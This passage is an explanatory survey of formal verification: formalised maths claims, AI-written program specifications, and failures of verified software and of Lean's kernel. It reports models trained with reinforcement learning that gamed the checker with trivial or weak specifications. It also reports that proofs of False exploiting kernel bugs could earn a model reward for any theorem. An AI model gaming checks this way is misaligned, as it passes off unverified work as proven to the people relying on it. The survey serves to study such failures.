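The format excludes any question that Mathlib lacks the definitions to state. Buzzard's example in Nguyễn's thread was the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, which equates two quantities attached to certain curves. In late 2025, Mathlib defined the curves but neither of the quantities. A model can also find a correct argument and still fail because the argument uses standard results that Mathlib lacks, which the model would first have to prove in Lean. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore think that scores may substantially understate mathematical ability. A model also gets no credit for showing that a conjecture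 would imply a famous unsolved one, although mathematicians often regard such a result as a final answer to a problem.

A pass in Lean also doesn't measure how interesting a result is, and the formal theorem may state less than its proof shows. One of Astra's results concerns networks in which any piece with *n* points can be made two-colourable by removing at most *f*(*n*) links. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however slowly *f* grows. Astra disproved this by showing that three colours are always enough if *f* grows slowly enough. The Lean theorem establishes only that some such *f* exists. Bloom read the proof and found that it seems to work for a specific *f*, roughly log *n* / log log *n*. The First Proof project instead has human referees grade written proofs, and they can take novelty into account.

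### The Navier–Stokes claim

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for settling whether a flow that starts smoothly must stay smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time. Charles Fefferman wrote the official description, which lists four statements. Proving any one of them would solve the problem. Under statements A and B, smooth solutions always exist when no outside force acts on the fluid. Under C and D, no smooth solution exists for some smooth starting flow and some smooth outside force. A and C concern a fluid that fills all of space, while B and D concern one whose motion repeats at regular intervals in every direction.

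OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) announced that an internal system had proved statements C and D. OpenAI had given all four statements to separate groups of agents. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents and reached its proof 88 hours after the effort began. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours putting the proof into Lean and verifying it.

The outside force made some observers doubt that this was the right question. Scientific American describes forcing as a part of the problem that people often ignore. The Next Web, in *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof…*, treats the force as the central issue and takes OpenAI's decision not to claim the prize money as a sign of doubt about whether the result meets the criteria. That doubt is hard to reconcile with the official text, which explicitly allows a force in statements C and D. This time,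 the author of the question could also be asked. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine, for *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, that he was "thrilled that the problem was solved".

The text does require the force to be smooth. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose methods OpenAI's proof draws on, had already constructed singularities with forces too rough to qualify. A Lean statement that got this condition wrong would describe a much easier problem.

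OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the public repository for the proof, matches its two main Lean theorems to statements C and D in Fefferman's official problem description. It also includes files for Comparator, so outsiders can confirm that the proof establishes those theorems. Someone still has to compare the theorems with Fefferman's text, condition by condition.

Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation*, an independent translation, puts all four statements into Lean and labels each condition with its number in the official text. One condition is that the starting velocity must fade quickly at great distances. If a translator left it out of statement C, the statement would become trivially true. A fluid moving at the same speed everywhere in infinite space has infinite energy from the start, and the official problem counts only solutions with finite energy,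 so this flow would have no solution that counts, even though nothing breaks down. OpenAI's fluid starts at rest, so its proof doesn't use this shortcut, but a similar condition applies to the force. The repository's short summary of the theorems mentions neither condition, so a reviewer has to read the Lean code to make the comparison.

Mistakes of this kind have occurred in practice. The Navier–Stokes statement in *Millennium Prize Problems in Lean 4*, another public collection, needed repeated repairs in 2026. One repair removed a single statement that joined alternatives with "or". Proving such a statement would not meet the prize's requirement for a proof of one particular alternative, because logic alone can prove that A or C holds. If A is false, some starting flow has no smooth solution even without a force, which makes C true.

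OpenAI could use Lean to test whether its theorems imply DeepMind's versions of C and D. Neither its announcement nor the repository's overview mentions such a test.

A study published on 6 October by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the proof in OpenAI's written paper, Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two different proofs. If so, Lean has checked only the one in the code, and mathematicians who want to rely on the written paper have to check it themselves. To win a prize under the Clay Institute's rules, a solution must first appear in an approved academic outlet and then withstand a period of scrutiny, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims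 AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper claiming that a fluid can break down with no outside force, which is the version that sceptics of OpenAI's result had in mind. The same day, Alpöge announced that he and Claude, Anthropic's model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He provided the proof as Lean code that he doesn't yet fully understand.

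Accounts of the outside checks differ. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reports that specialists have certified the Riemann proof, but that nobody outside the team has checked the Navier–Stokes one. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why* reports that nobody outside the two teams has publicly confirmed that either Lean statement expresses the real problem. Both accounts could be true if the specialists checked only the proof. Comparing the Riemann statement with the real problem may be quick, because Mathlib already contains a statement of the hypothesis that the proof could use. The Navier–Stokes statement has many more conditions to compare, and the team has yet to release a numerical certificate that the proof depends on.

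## How do written requirements become program specifications, and how strong are the ones that models write?

A proof can also show that a computer program meets its specification, a precise statement in a formal language of what the program must do. A checker confirms that this holds for every possible input, whereas ordinary testing covers only the inputs somebody thought to try. The specification is the surrogate, and like a formal theorem statement, it may not mean what its author intended. A programmer may also start from something less precise than an informal theorem, such as the request "sort this list".

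### Preconditions, postconditions and a sorting program

A specification usually consists of a precondition, which must be true before the program runs, and a postcondition, which must be true when it finishes. Binary search, for example, finds a word in a list by repeatedly halving the list. This works only if the list is sorted, so that is the precondition. The postcondition is that the program returns the word's position or reports that the word is missing. If the list is unsorted, any answer is consistent with the specification.

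A Hoare triple, named after Tony Hoare, combines these parts. It is written {*P*} *C* {*Q*} and means that if *P* is true before the program *C* runs, and *C* finishes, then *Q* is true afterwards. For example, {*x* = 3} *x* := *x* + 1 {*x* = 4} is a true triple. A program that never finishes satisfies every triple, so proof tools usually check separately that the program stops.

Here is a first attempt at specifying a sorting program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker:

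```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
{
  b := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is the postcondition that the output *b* is in ascending order. The specification has no precondition, because any list of whole numbers can be sorted. The program ignores its input and always returns an empty list. It meets the specification, because an empty list has no two entries in the wrong order.

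A second postcondition, `ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)`, rules this out. A multiset records how often each value occurs but not the order, so the output must be a rearrangement of the input. With both postconditions, each input has exactly one permitted output.

The stronger version still doesn't limit running time or memory, or say how to order records that tie. A program could try every possible ordering until it found an ascending one, which for 20 different numbers could take more than two quintillion attempts. If the program sorts customer records by age, two customers aged 40 may come out in either order. People who sort by name and then by age usually expect customers of the same age to stay in alphabetical order, a property programmers call stability. Another postcondition could require stability, but speed is harder to specify because it isn't a property of the output.

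### How Dafny, Verus and Lean check a program

Dafny turns a program and its specification into logical formulas that must all hold. It passes these to an SMT solver, a program that tries to prove them automatically. The solver may fail to prove a true formula, but if it works correctly it never accepts a false one.

Loops need extra help, because the solver can't follow every possible number of repetitions. The programmer or model has to supply a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass. Yan, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Re:Form*, give a toy example that adds the whole numbers up to *n* and has the postcondition *s* = *n*(*n* + 1)/2. A program for this can start with *s* and *i* at 0. On each pass it adds *i* to *s* and then raises *i* by 1, stopping once *i* is greater than *n*. With the invariant *s* = *i*(*i* − 1)/2, Dafny has to prove three things:

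- The invariant is true at the start, when both sides are 0.
- Each pass keeps it true. The new total is *i*(*i* − 1)/2 + *i*, which equals (*i* + 1)*i*/2, the same formula with *i* + 1 in place of *i*.
- It gives the postcondition at the end. A second invariant keeps *i* from exceeding *n* + 1, so *i* must be exactly *n* + 1 when the loop stops.

The precondition is that *n* is at least −1. If *n* were −2, the program would return 0, but the formula gives 1.

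Verus does similar work for programs in Rust, a widely used language. Rust's ordinary integers have a fixed size, so the proof must also show that no calculation produces a number too big to store. In Lean, the program is a definition, and a theorem states that it meets the specification. A person or model proves the theorem with tactics, and Lean's kernel checks the proof as it would any other. Dafny and Verus leave much more of the proof to the solver than Lean does.

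When one Dafny method calls another, the checker uses only the second method's specification, not its code. A weak specification therefore also limits what anyone can prove about the rest of the software. If `Sort` has only the first postcondition, a program that calls it can't even assume that its original data is still there.

### Programs written to fit a specification

*A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) uses "vericoding" to mean having a language model write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. The benchmark contains 12,504 specifications, about half of them new. People had written some of the specifications for earlier benchmarks. Language models produced others from programming exercises and software library documentation, and translated specifications between Dafny, Verus and Lean. An LLM judge compared the translations with their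 sources, and people inspected a sample.

Each model received a specification with gaps for the code and proof. A script checked the answer for tricks such as `assume(false)`, which makes anything provable, and then ran the proof checker. On most tasks a model had five attempts and could use the error messages from the previous attempt to guide the next. Together, the nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if at least one model solved it. The best single model in each language solved 68%, 31% and 18% respectively.

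Bursuc and colleagues think Lean did worst mainly because models learn it from mathematics and see little program verification. The mix of tasks also differs between languages, so the gaps in scores don't measure the languages alone. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would presumably do better. On an older test in which models only had to complete proofs for existing Dafny programs, the best single-model result rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% about a year later.

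These rates count every proof that passed, even if the specification was bad. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a random sample of successes and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poorly translated ones. In nearly a quarter of the sample, the model had solved a different problem from the one intended. When a specification was weak, the models sometimes wrote a trivial program that satisfied it.

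One task is to add two numbers written as lists of binary digits, lowest digit first. The output must contain only 0s and 1s and represent the sum. These requirements don't fix the output's length, because adding zeros at the end doesn't change the number. The Lean version also contains an ordinary function that converts a list of digits into a whole number. A program could use it to convert both lists, let Lean add the results, and convert the answer back, without doing any binary addition itself. The Verus version prevents this by making the function available only in proofs.

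### How specifications written by models go wrong

In vericoding, the model takes the specification as given. A model that also writes the specification can make several kinds of mistake, as the sorting program illustrates.

| Fault | Example for the sorting program | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | The output is in ascending order | Some wrong programs pass, including the one that returns an empty list |
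| Trivial | The output's length is at least 0 | Every program that finishes passes |
| Unprovable | Both correct postconditions, but no usable loop invariant | A correct program fails |
| Misled | The output lists each different value once, a rule copied from a program that wrongly drops duplicates | The faulty program passes, and a correct one fails |
| Wrong | The output is a rearrangement in which every number is larger than the one before | No program can pass, because the input 2, 2 has no permitted output |

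Yan and colleagues show how training can encourage weak specifications. They taught small models to add specifications to Dafny programs using about 3,000 worked examples, then trained them with reinforcement learning on another 4,500 programs. At first, the reward depended only on whether the answer compiled and Dafny could verify it. Under that reward, the largest model's specifications passed 92.6% of the time, but only 37.3% were at least as strong as the reference specifications, which Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written. The models had learned to leave out anything that was hard to prove, and some specifications included postconditions such as `"abc" == "abc"`.

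The researchers then added a reward for specifications at least as strong as the reference. The pass rate fell to 85.9%, but the share of specifications that were strong enough rose to 55.3%. They later analysed 115 failures of a smaller model trained with this extra reward. Of these, 52.2% were weak, 44.3% were unverifiable and 3.5% were trivial. Trivial specifications were probably rare because they did not earn the new reward. The figure for weak ones may be too high, because it includes some cases where the comparison with the reference failed for technical reasons.

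Yan and colleagues gave their models only the code, without any statement of what its author wanted. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models both the written requirement and a program that might be wrong. They used 1,403 C programs written by people for programming contests, 903 of them faulty. Three models wrote specifications for the Frama-C checker without being told which programs had faults.

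A faulty program should not pass, because a faithful specification would expose the fault. Each of the three models produced a faithful specification for only about a quarter of the faulty programs. Most of the other specifications didn't compile, contradicted the requirement, or were too complicated for the researchers' tests to classify. Few faulty programs passed, and those that did had usually misled the model. Of the 33 that passed with GPT-5.5, the strongest model, 27 had misled specifications and 6 had weak ones. Wang and colleagues sorted the specifications by running the programs on test cases, a method that agreed only moderately with human analysis. They also switched off the models' reasoning mode, so these results may understate what the models can do.

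Copying a specification from the code can make a program easier to verify, as one contest problem shows. The problem describes a diamond of cells that gains an outer layer at each step, and asks for the number of cells at step *n*. A correct program returns 2*n*(*n* − 1) + 1. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 copied this formula into the postcondition and the program passed immediately, but a copied formula would pass even if it were wrong. Given the requirement as well, GPT-5.5 described the diamond's growth layer by layer. This was closer to the requirement, but the solvers couldn't prove that the growth leads to the formula. Across all three models, correct programs passed more often when the model was given only the code (22.7%) than when it was also given the requirement (18.5%).

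A failed check is also weak evidence that a program is faulty. Of GPT-5.5's specifications that compiled, 95% of those written for faulty programs rejected the program, but so did 67% of those written for correct programs. A pass is more informative, although about one in five of the programs that passed were faulty. That share depends on the mix of programs, and this benchmark has more faulty programs than correct ones.

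Giving the model the checker's error messages and letting it try again helped overall, but the number of faithful specifications GPT-5.5 wrote for faulty programs peaked after one round of repair and then fell. A failed proof can mean the specification is wrong or the program is. If the model treats the program as correct, its repairs make the specification match the faulty behaviour more closely.

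Wang and colleagues also tested HoarePrompt, a method in which a model describes in ordinary English what is true at each point in a program, then judges whether the program meets the requirement. On a subset of the programs, HoarePrompt with GPT-5.5 accepted 87.5% of the correct ones and 6.4% of the faulty ones. On the full set, GPT-5.5's formal specifications accepted only about 25% of the correct programs and fewer than 4% of the faulty ones. The model's informal judgement was far more useful for deciding whether a program was correct, even though the formal checker is reliable.

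### Testing how strong a specification is

Yan and colleagues measured a specification's strength by comparing it with a reference specification. It counts as at least as strong if it allows every input the reference allows and its postcondition implies the reference's postcondition on those inputs. Dafny can attempt to prove both conditions.

Comparing a model's specification with a reference works only as well as the reference. In one of their examples, the reference for a program that handles weather data requires every reading to be at least −273.15, which is absolute zero in degrees Celsius, but applies the same limit to humidity and pressure. A model's specification required humidity and pressure not to be negative, which makes more sense. This counts against the model's specification because the reference allows a humidity of −5.

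The comparison can also be hard to interpret. Another program looks for a princess in a grid and returns her position. The model trained only to pass the checker wrote a specification that guaranteed little more than that the two coordinates were within a certain range. After training with the extra reward, the model wrote one that required the princess to be at the returned position, and an answer of (−1, −1) to mean there is no princess. Yan and colleagues call this specification strictly stronger than the reference, but as printed, its two conditions apply only when both coordinates are −1 or neither is, so a program could return (−1, 3) for any grid.

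Mutation testing measures the strength of a specification without comparing it to a reference. A tool makes small changes to a correct program, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and the checker tests each altered version against the same specification. The mutation score is the share of altered versions that fail. A low score suggests that the specification is weak, but even a good specification can lose points because some changes don't affect what the program does. For example, a program that returns the larger of two numbers gives the same result whether it compares them with "greater than" or "greater than or equal to", so the altered version should pass.

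*DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) replaces the score with a certificate that anyone can check. The paper defines a specification as strong if it permits exactly one output for every allowed input, and weak if it permits more than one output for some input.

Their tool certifies that a specification is weak by finding an altered program that still satisfies it and an input on which the altered program and the original return different results. For example, one program calculates how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step is too high. Its only postcondition is that the result is at least 0. For a ladder with a single rung at height 463 and a maximum step of 1, the program returns 462. The tool replaced it with a program that always returns 0, which also satisfies the postcondition.

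To certify that a specification is strong, the tool writes a short program that calls the original twice with the same input. Dafny must prove that the two outputs are equal, using only the specification. For sorting, this fails if the only postcondition is ascending order, because one call could return an empty list and the other the sorted input. With the second postcondition, that the output is a rearrangement of the input, the proof should succeed because two ascending rearrangements of the same numbers must be identical, although Dafny may need hints.

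Silva and colleagues applied this to 3,910 methods from two benchmarks. The tool certified 91.3% automatically, and the researchers supplied certificates for the rest. They found 3,323 weak specifications and 587 strong ones. These counts don't show how often models write weak specifications, because one benchmark includes a weak version of each specification, which a model was asked to write. That benchmark's labels were also unreliable, since 70.2% of the specifications labelled strong in its single-method files were weak. Human annotators labelled the other benchmark, and about one in ten of the specifications they labelled strong was weak.

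Of the 431 weak specifications in a random sample, 69% accepted a program that only returned default values such as 0, like the sorting program that returns an empty list.

A strong specification can still be wrong. "Descending order, and a rearrangement of the input" would count as strong because it permits exactly one output for each list, but it describes the wrong program for someone who wants ascending order. A misled specification can also be strong if it describes a faulty program exactly. Conversely, a perfectly accurate specification would count as weak if the requirement itself permits several answers, as when a customer wants any free seat on a train.

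### Company policies as logic

Companies also have written rules that aren't about software, and customers or staff may ask a chatbot about them. Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, part of its Bedrock service for building AI applications, test a chatbot's answers against such rules. A language model first translates a policy document into variables and logical rules, which the company can review and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, a model translates the question and answer into the same variables, and a solver checks whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or is merely compatible with them.

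Suppose a staff handbook says, "Employees who have worked here for a year may take parental leave." This translates directly into the rule "if *months* ≥ 12, then *eligible*." A chatbot tells someone who joined three months ago that she can't take leave. Most readers would agree, because they take the sentence to mean that *only* employees who have worked there for a year may take leave. But the logical rule doesn't cover newer employees, so a solver can neither confirm the chatbot's answer nor reject the opposite one. The rule is too weak, like the first sorting specification, and the company has to add that employees with less than 12 months are not eligible. It also has to decide whether a year of part-time work counts, which the handbook may not settle.

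Amazon advertised "up to 99% verification accuracy" when it made the tool generally available in August 2025. The figure is Amazon's own, and "up to" describes the best case. It also can't account for rules that were approved in the wrong form, because the solver treats approved rules as correct. According to Amazon's documentation, the tool ignores any part of an answer that doesn't relate to the policy, so an answer can pass even if it contains a false statement about something else.

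## What still goes wrong in software that has been proved correct?

A proof shows that, under certain assumptions, a program meets its specification. Verified software can fail even if the proof is correct, because the specification may describe the wrong behaviour or an assumption may be false. The **trusted base** is everything the proof relies on but does not check. It includes the proof checker, the compiler that turns the program into machine instructions, the runtime (support code for jobs such as allocating memory), the hardware, and any assumptions about files, networks and users.

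Suppose a company has a verified program that sorts customer records by age. It could still go wrong in six ways.

| Source of the failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The requirement was wrong | The company asked for records in order of age but needed them in order of joining date |
| The specification misstated the requirement | The company wanted the oldest customers first, but the specification puts the youngest first |
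| Nobody specified part of the program | The proof covers the sorting but not the code that reads the file, which loses the last record |
| An assumption about the environment was false | The proof assumes that the file stays the same during reading, but another program is changing it |
| A tool the proof relies on had a fault | The compiler mistranslates a comparison |
| Nobody ran the proof | The developers switched off the checker for one slow file and forgot to switch it back on |

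### lean-zip: an overflow and a crash outside the proofs

lean-zip is a version of the compression library zlib written in Lean. Ten AI agents built the program and its proofs on their own. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged would satisfy that theorem too, but lean-zip also has proofs about the separate stages of compression.

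The blog post *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the verified program. Its author gave the code to a Claude agent, after removing the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn that the code was verified and give up early. The agent relied mainly on fuzzing, running the program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes. Sixteen fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times over about 19 hours. The agent also wrote 48 files by hand, based on known attacks against zlib.

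It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two faults elsewhere. An attacker could trigger both through the size that a ZIP archive lists for a file inside it.

The first fault was in Lean's runtime. To store *n* bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + *n* bytes of memory, but it calculates this with 64-bit numbers, which go back to zero after 2⁶⁴ − 1. If the archive gives the largest possible size, *n* = 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum comes out as 23. The runtime reserves 23 bytes, then starts copying in as much data as the file contains. A 156-byte archive was enough to cause this buffer overflow, a kind of fault that attackers often use to take over programs.

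The second fault was in lean-zip's own archive parser, which reads ZIP headers and which no theorem covered. If a header gives a file size of several exabytes, the program requests more memory than the computer has and crashes. The `unzip` program first compares that size with the size of the archive. This check would have stopped both attacks on lean-zip, but the overflow would have remained in Lean's runtime, where other programs could trigger it.

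The clean result for the verified code is weaker evidence for proofs than it seems. Lean, like several other modern languages, prevents most memory errors even in unverified code. In addition, the fuzzers looked for crashes and memory errors, whereas the main theorem rules out wrong output.

### libcrux: correct code and a wrong specification

Cryspen, a company that develops verified cryptography, maintains libcrux, a library that includes an implementation of ML-KEM. Two parties can use ML-KEM to agree on a secret key, and the method should withstand quantum computers. To save space, ML-KEM compresses numbers between 0 and 3328 to *d* bits each, and later expands them to roughly their original values. With *d* = 4 there are 16 compressed values, so the expanded values should be about 3329/16, or 208, apart.

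To expand *x*, the official standard multiplies it by 3329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. Programmers usually do such rounding by adding half the divisor before dividing and then dropping the remainder. Half of 2ᵈ is 2ᵈ⁻¹, which is 8 when *d* = 4. But libcrux's formal specification added 1664, about half of 3329. That constant belongs in the compression step, where the divisor is 3329. For *d* = 4 and *x* = 1, the results are:

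- Standard: (3329 + 8) / 16 = 208.6, which becomes 208.
- Specification: (3329 + 1664) / 16 = 312.1, which becomes 312.

The wrong constant adds about half a step to every value. The program itself used the right formula.

Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* reported this in February 2026. It claims that the specification disagrees with the standard on every input for five values of *d*. That is a slight exaggeration, because when *d* = 11, half a step is less than 1, and both formulas turn 0 into 0 and 1 into 2.

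Running the proof should have exposed the mistake, because nobody can prove that correct code matches a formula that gives different answers. But the developers had put the relevant module on a list of files whose proofs the checker accepts without examining, much as Lean accepts `sorry`. Cryspen's documentation still listed the module as verified.

Symbolic Software found a second error in the specification, a missing conversion step in encryption, which the skipped proofs also hid. It also found a false lemma that certain numbers between 0 and 4095 always fit in a single bit. A developer had added the lemma while replacing skipped proofs with real ones. By default, the build system skipped modules that were slow to verify, including the one containing this lemma, and Symbolic Software found no script in the project that turned on the full check.

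Symbolic Software is a rival of Cryspen, and the two were already in a dispute over earlier faults. Symbolic Software says that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account, closed its proposed fixes for those faults, and merged copies of the fixes four days later. Cryspen's co-founder, Bhargavan (2026), wrote in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had yet found a bug in libcrux's verified code, and that recent faults were in unverified parts, such as a fallback for certain processors. He also promised more precise documentation. Symbolic Software published the specification errors later the same day and quoted his post, so the post doesn't address them.

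Bhargavan also says that every change must pass verification of all the code before Cryspen merges it. This is hard to reconcile with the list of skipped modules, although an automated run that skips a module can still finish without an error. There is little outside opinion. flyingpenguin's blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* sides with the critic and quotes Bhargavan's admission to The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories", but that concerns security warnings to users rather than the specification. Still, anyone can check the wrong constant by redoing the arithmetic, whatever the critic's motives.

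Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software later counted thirteen vulnerabilities in two Cryspen libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications or proofs (*Verification Theatre*, 2026). One of the nine caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The two ML-KEM specification errors left the program's output correct, so Bhargavan's claim about the verified code still holds if a bug means wrong behaviour. But users did not have the proof that the documentation had promised. Kobeissi found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptography, though he also found that the two projects differ greatly in how they document what they have proved and how they run their proofs.

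### When the proof checker is wrong

In July 2026, Lean accepted a proof of a false statement. The Collatz conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it if it is even, or triple it and add 1 if it is odd, you always reach 1. On 25 July, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. Lean's kernel accepted it and listed no suspicious assumptions. So did nanoda, an independent checker written in a different programming language.

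Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan traced the result to a fault in the kernel and reduced it to a short proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows. The fault involved definitions that nest one kind of object inside another. To handle these, the kernel generates a helper definition, which can omit parts of the original. The kernel never checked the omitted parts, so a proof could use them to treat one kind of object as another.

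Brossard (2026) used a fault in the Lean 4 kernel to prove that 0 = 1. The advisory, *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, is dated 2 August and states that no stable release contained a fix, but the release notes of Lean (2026) date the corrected version, 4.32.2, to 28 July. The notes also warn that the fault worked even against comparator, the strict proof-checking tool.

Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explains in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* that the fault was in the program, not in the logical theory behind it. The false proof depended on two unrelated faults, one in Lean's kernel and one in nanoda. The nanoda fault had been fixed a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the proof. De Moura concludes that checking with a second kernel still works if users keep both current.

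A second kernel doesn't catch everything. In August, OpenAI's Daniel Selsam reported another fault in Lean's kernel, which he had found with the company's internal models. An OpenAI agent used the fault to build two false proofs, and nanoda rejected both. But Lean's notes for version 4.33.1, released on 21 August, describe a different false proof that nanoda accepted. They also describe a memory fault in the runtime that could lead to a proof of `False` on machines with at least 18 GB of free memory.

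In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) exploited a mismatch between Lean's logic and its compiled code. For a request for one byte of text at an enormously distant position, the logical definition returned an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole text. A proof that used both results could show that an empty string equals a non-empty one, and from that contradiction prove anything. The proof relied on an optional command that makes Lean accept the compiled code's results, so the kernel was not at fault. The command added an entry to Lean's list of the proof's assumptions, so comparator's usual rule against non-standard assumptions would catch it.

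Mathematicians writing their own proofs are unlikely to trigger July's fault by accident, because it required a program that sends definitions directly to the kernel, bypassing the part of Lean that would have detected the error. The danger is greater when a model earns a reward for every proof that Lean accepts, because a proof of `False` would earn it that reward for any theorem. In a comment that Brossard quotes, De Moura predicted more such cases, since "AIs are really good at exploiting soundness bugs in the kernels". Models are also helping defenders find faults. Lean's notes for an earlier July release credit Patrick Hulin, working with GPT-5.6 Sol, with finding a separate kernel fault.

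Many other proof assistants, including Isabelle, have had similar faults, according to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a response to the Collatz episode.

### Networks, disks and memory

Distributed systems keep copies of the same data on several computers so that the service can survive if one fails. The protocols, or rules, that keep the copies consistent are notoriously hard to get right. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for faults in three verified research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and reported the results in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*.

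"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs in three verified systems, none of them in the protocols. Eleven were in or around the shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the disk. Three were in verification tools, and two of these could make a tool report an incorrect program as verified. The other two were in specifications.

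Many of the shim faults came from false assumptions about the environment. For example, Chapar assumed a reliable network but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. Suppose one user replaces an old message with a question, and a second user reads the question and posts a reply. If the network then delivers the old message again, Chapar overwrites the question with it, and a third user sees the reply but not the question.

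Verdi deleted its old backup before it had safely written the new one, so a crash at the wrong moment lost data. It also crashed when a recovering server was more than 500,000 requests behind. In that case, a function that came from verified code ran out of stack memory, a limited working area that the proof didn't account for.

IronFleet had no shim faults, but its specification was too weak. Networks sometimes deliver a request twice, so a server needs to recognise and ignore the copy. Otherwise it might make the same payment twice. IronFleet's servers did this correctly. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the protection off, and the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and didn't consider the protection part of the property they had set out to prove. They added a comment to the code to make this clear.

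Fonseca and colleagues then wrote a toolkit that tests only the parts that the proofs assume are correct, especially where these meet the verified code. It detects 13 of the 16 faults. The code connecting the two is usually a few hundred lines long, so testing it thoroughly is practical. The researchers didn't look for faults in the operating system, the core of the verifier or the hardware, so their count leaves out much of the trusted base.

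### When the requirement is wrong

A program can also meet its specification exactly and still be wrong. Erdős problem 124 had this kind of fault if Erdős accidentally left out a condition in 1997. In software, the best-known evidence comes from spacecraft. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) examined the faults that engineers found while testing the software of two NASA probes, and classed 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo as potentially significant or catastrophic. The most common causes were differences between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, and misunderstandings about how the software would interact with the rest of the spacecraft.

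Lutz wasn't studying verified software, and testing caught these faults before the software went into use. But proving that the software met its written requirements would not have removed an error in the requirements themselves. Engineers also can't always complete the requirements before they start. In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) report that developers of complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after deployment.

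Developers sometimes use an existing program as the standard instead of writing requirements. Klaus (2026), in *Hardening Linux's C Code*, describes a rewrite of the Linux code that reads descriptions of video formats from cameras. Her team wanted the new version to behave like the old one, and after they fixed one mismatch, the two agreed on all 54,019 test inputs. But both miscalculated the size of some large video frames, and a proof that the two always agree would have left that mistake in place. They multiplied the bits per pixel by the width and height and then divided by 8, but the product can be too large for the 32-bit number that holds it. At 32 bits per pixel, a frame of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels needs 512 megabytes, but the product is exactly 2³², which wraps round to zero.

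The team found it only because an earlier disagreement between the versions, caused by a compiler setting, led them to look at the number itself. They found another of their mistakes during the proof, when an AI prover produced a counterexample to a lemma that had seemed obviously true. In the counterexample, a running total grew too large. Trying to prove a statement can reveal that it is false, but only if it conflicts with the program or with other statements. The old and new Linux code did not conflict over the frame size.

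### Smith and Fetzer on the limits of proof

Two philosophers argued in the 1980s that some of these failures are unavoidable. Brian Cantwell Smith's *The Limits of Correctness* (1985) opens with an incident from 1960, when an American early-warning system reported a massive Soviet missile attack. Its radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon, which the designers hadn't thought about.

Smith argues that a program can be provably correct and still do something disastrous. People who write a program first form a model of the part of the world that matters, such as a sky that contains aircraft, missiles and satellites. They then write both the specification and the program in terms of that model. A proof compares the specification with the program, but the computer acts in the world, and every model leaves things out.

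James Fetzer's *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) argues that a proof about a running program is only as certain as the evidence that the compiler and hardware work as described. Mathematicians can prove what a program does on an abstract machine because they define how that machine behaves. People can learn how a physical computer behaves only by observing it, and a later observation may contradict what they have learned.

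Ten computer scientists wrote to the journal to condemn Fetzer's article. A common objection was that he had attacked a claim nobody in the field made, since researchers already knew that their proofs depended on assumptions about the machine. Avra Cohn, who had worked on verifying a microprocessor called Viper, accepted Fetzer's central point. In *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989), she wrote that people can verify a description of a device but not the device itself. She worried that customers might take "verified" to mean more than that. Symbolic Software made much the same complaint about Cryspen.

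A more practical reply is that engineers often use mathematics this way. Bridge calculations also depend on a model of steel and wind, and nobody considers them useless for that reason. Researchers can also prove some of their assumptions. IronFleet's developers proved that their messages always fit the network's size limit. Verdi's developers did not, and its servers failed when messages grew too large. Such a proof still relies on other assumptions, such as the size of the limit, so some always remain. Smith's problem is harder to reduce, because nobody can prove that a model includes everything that matters.

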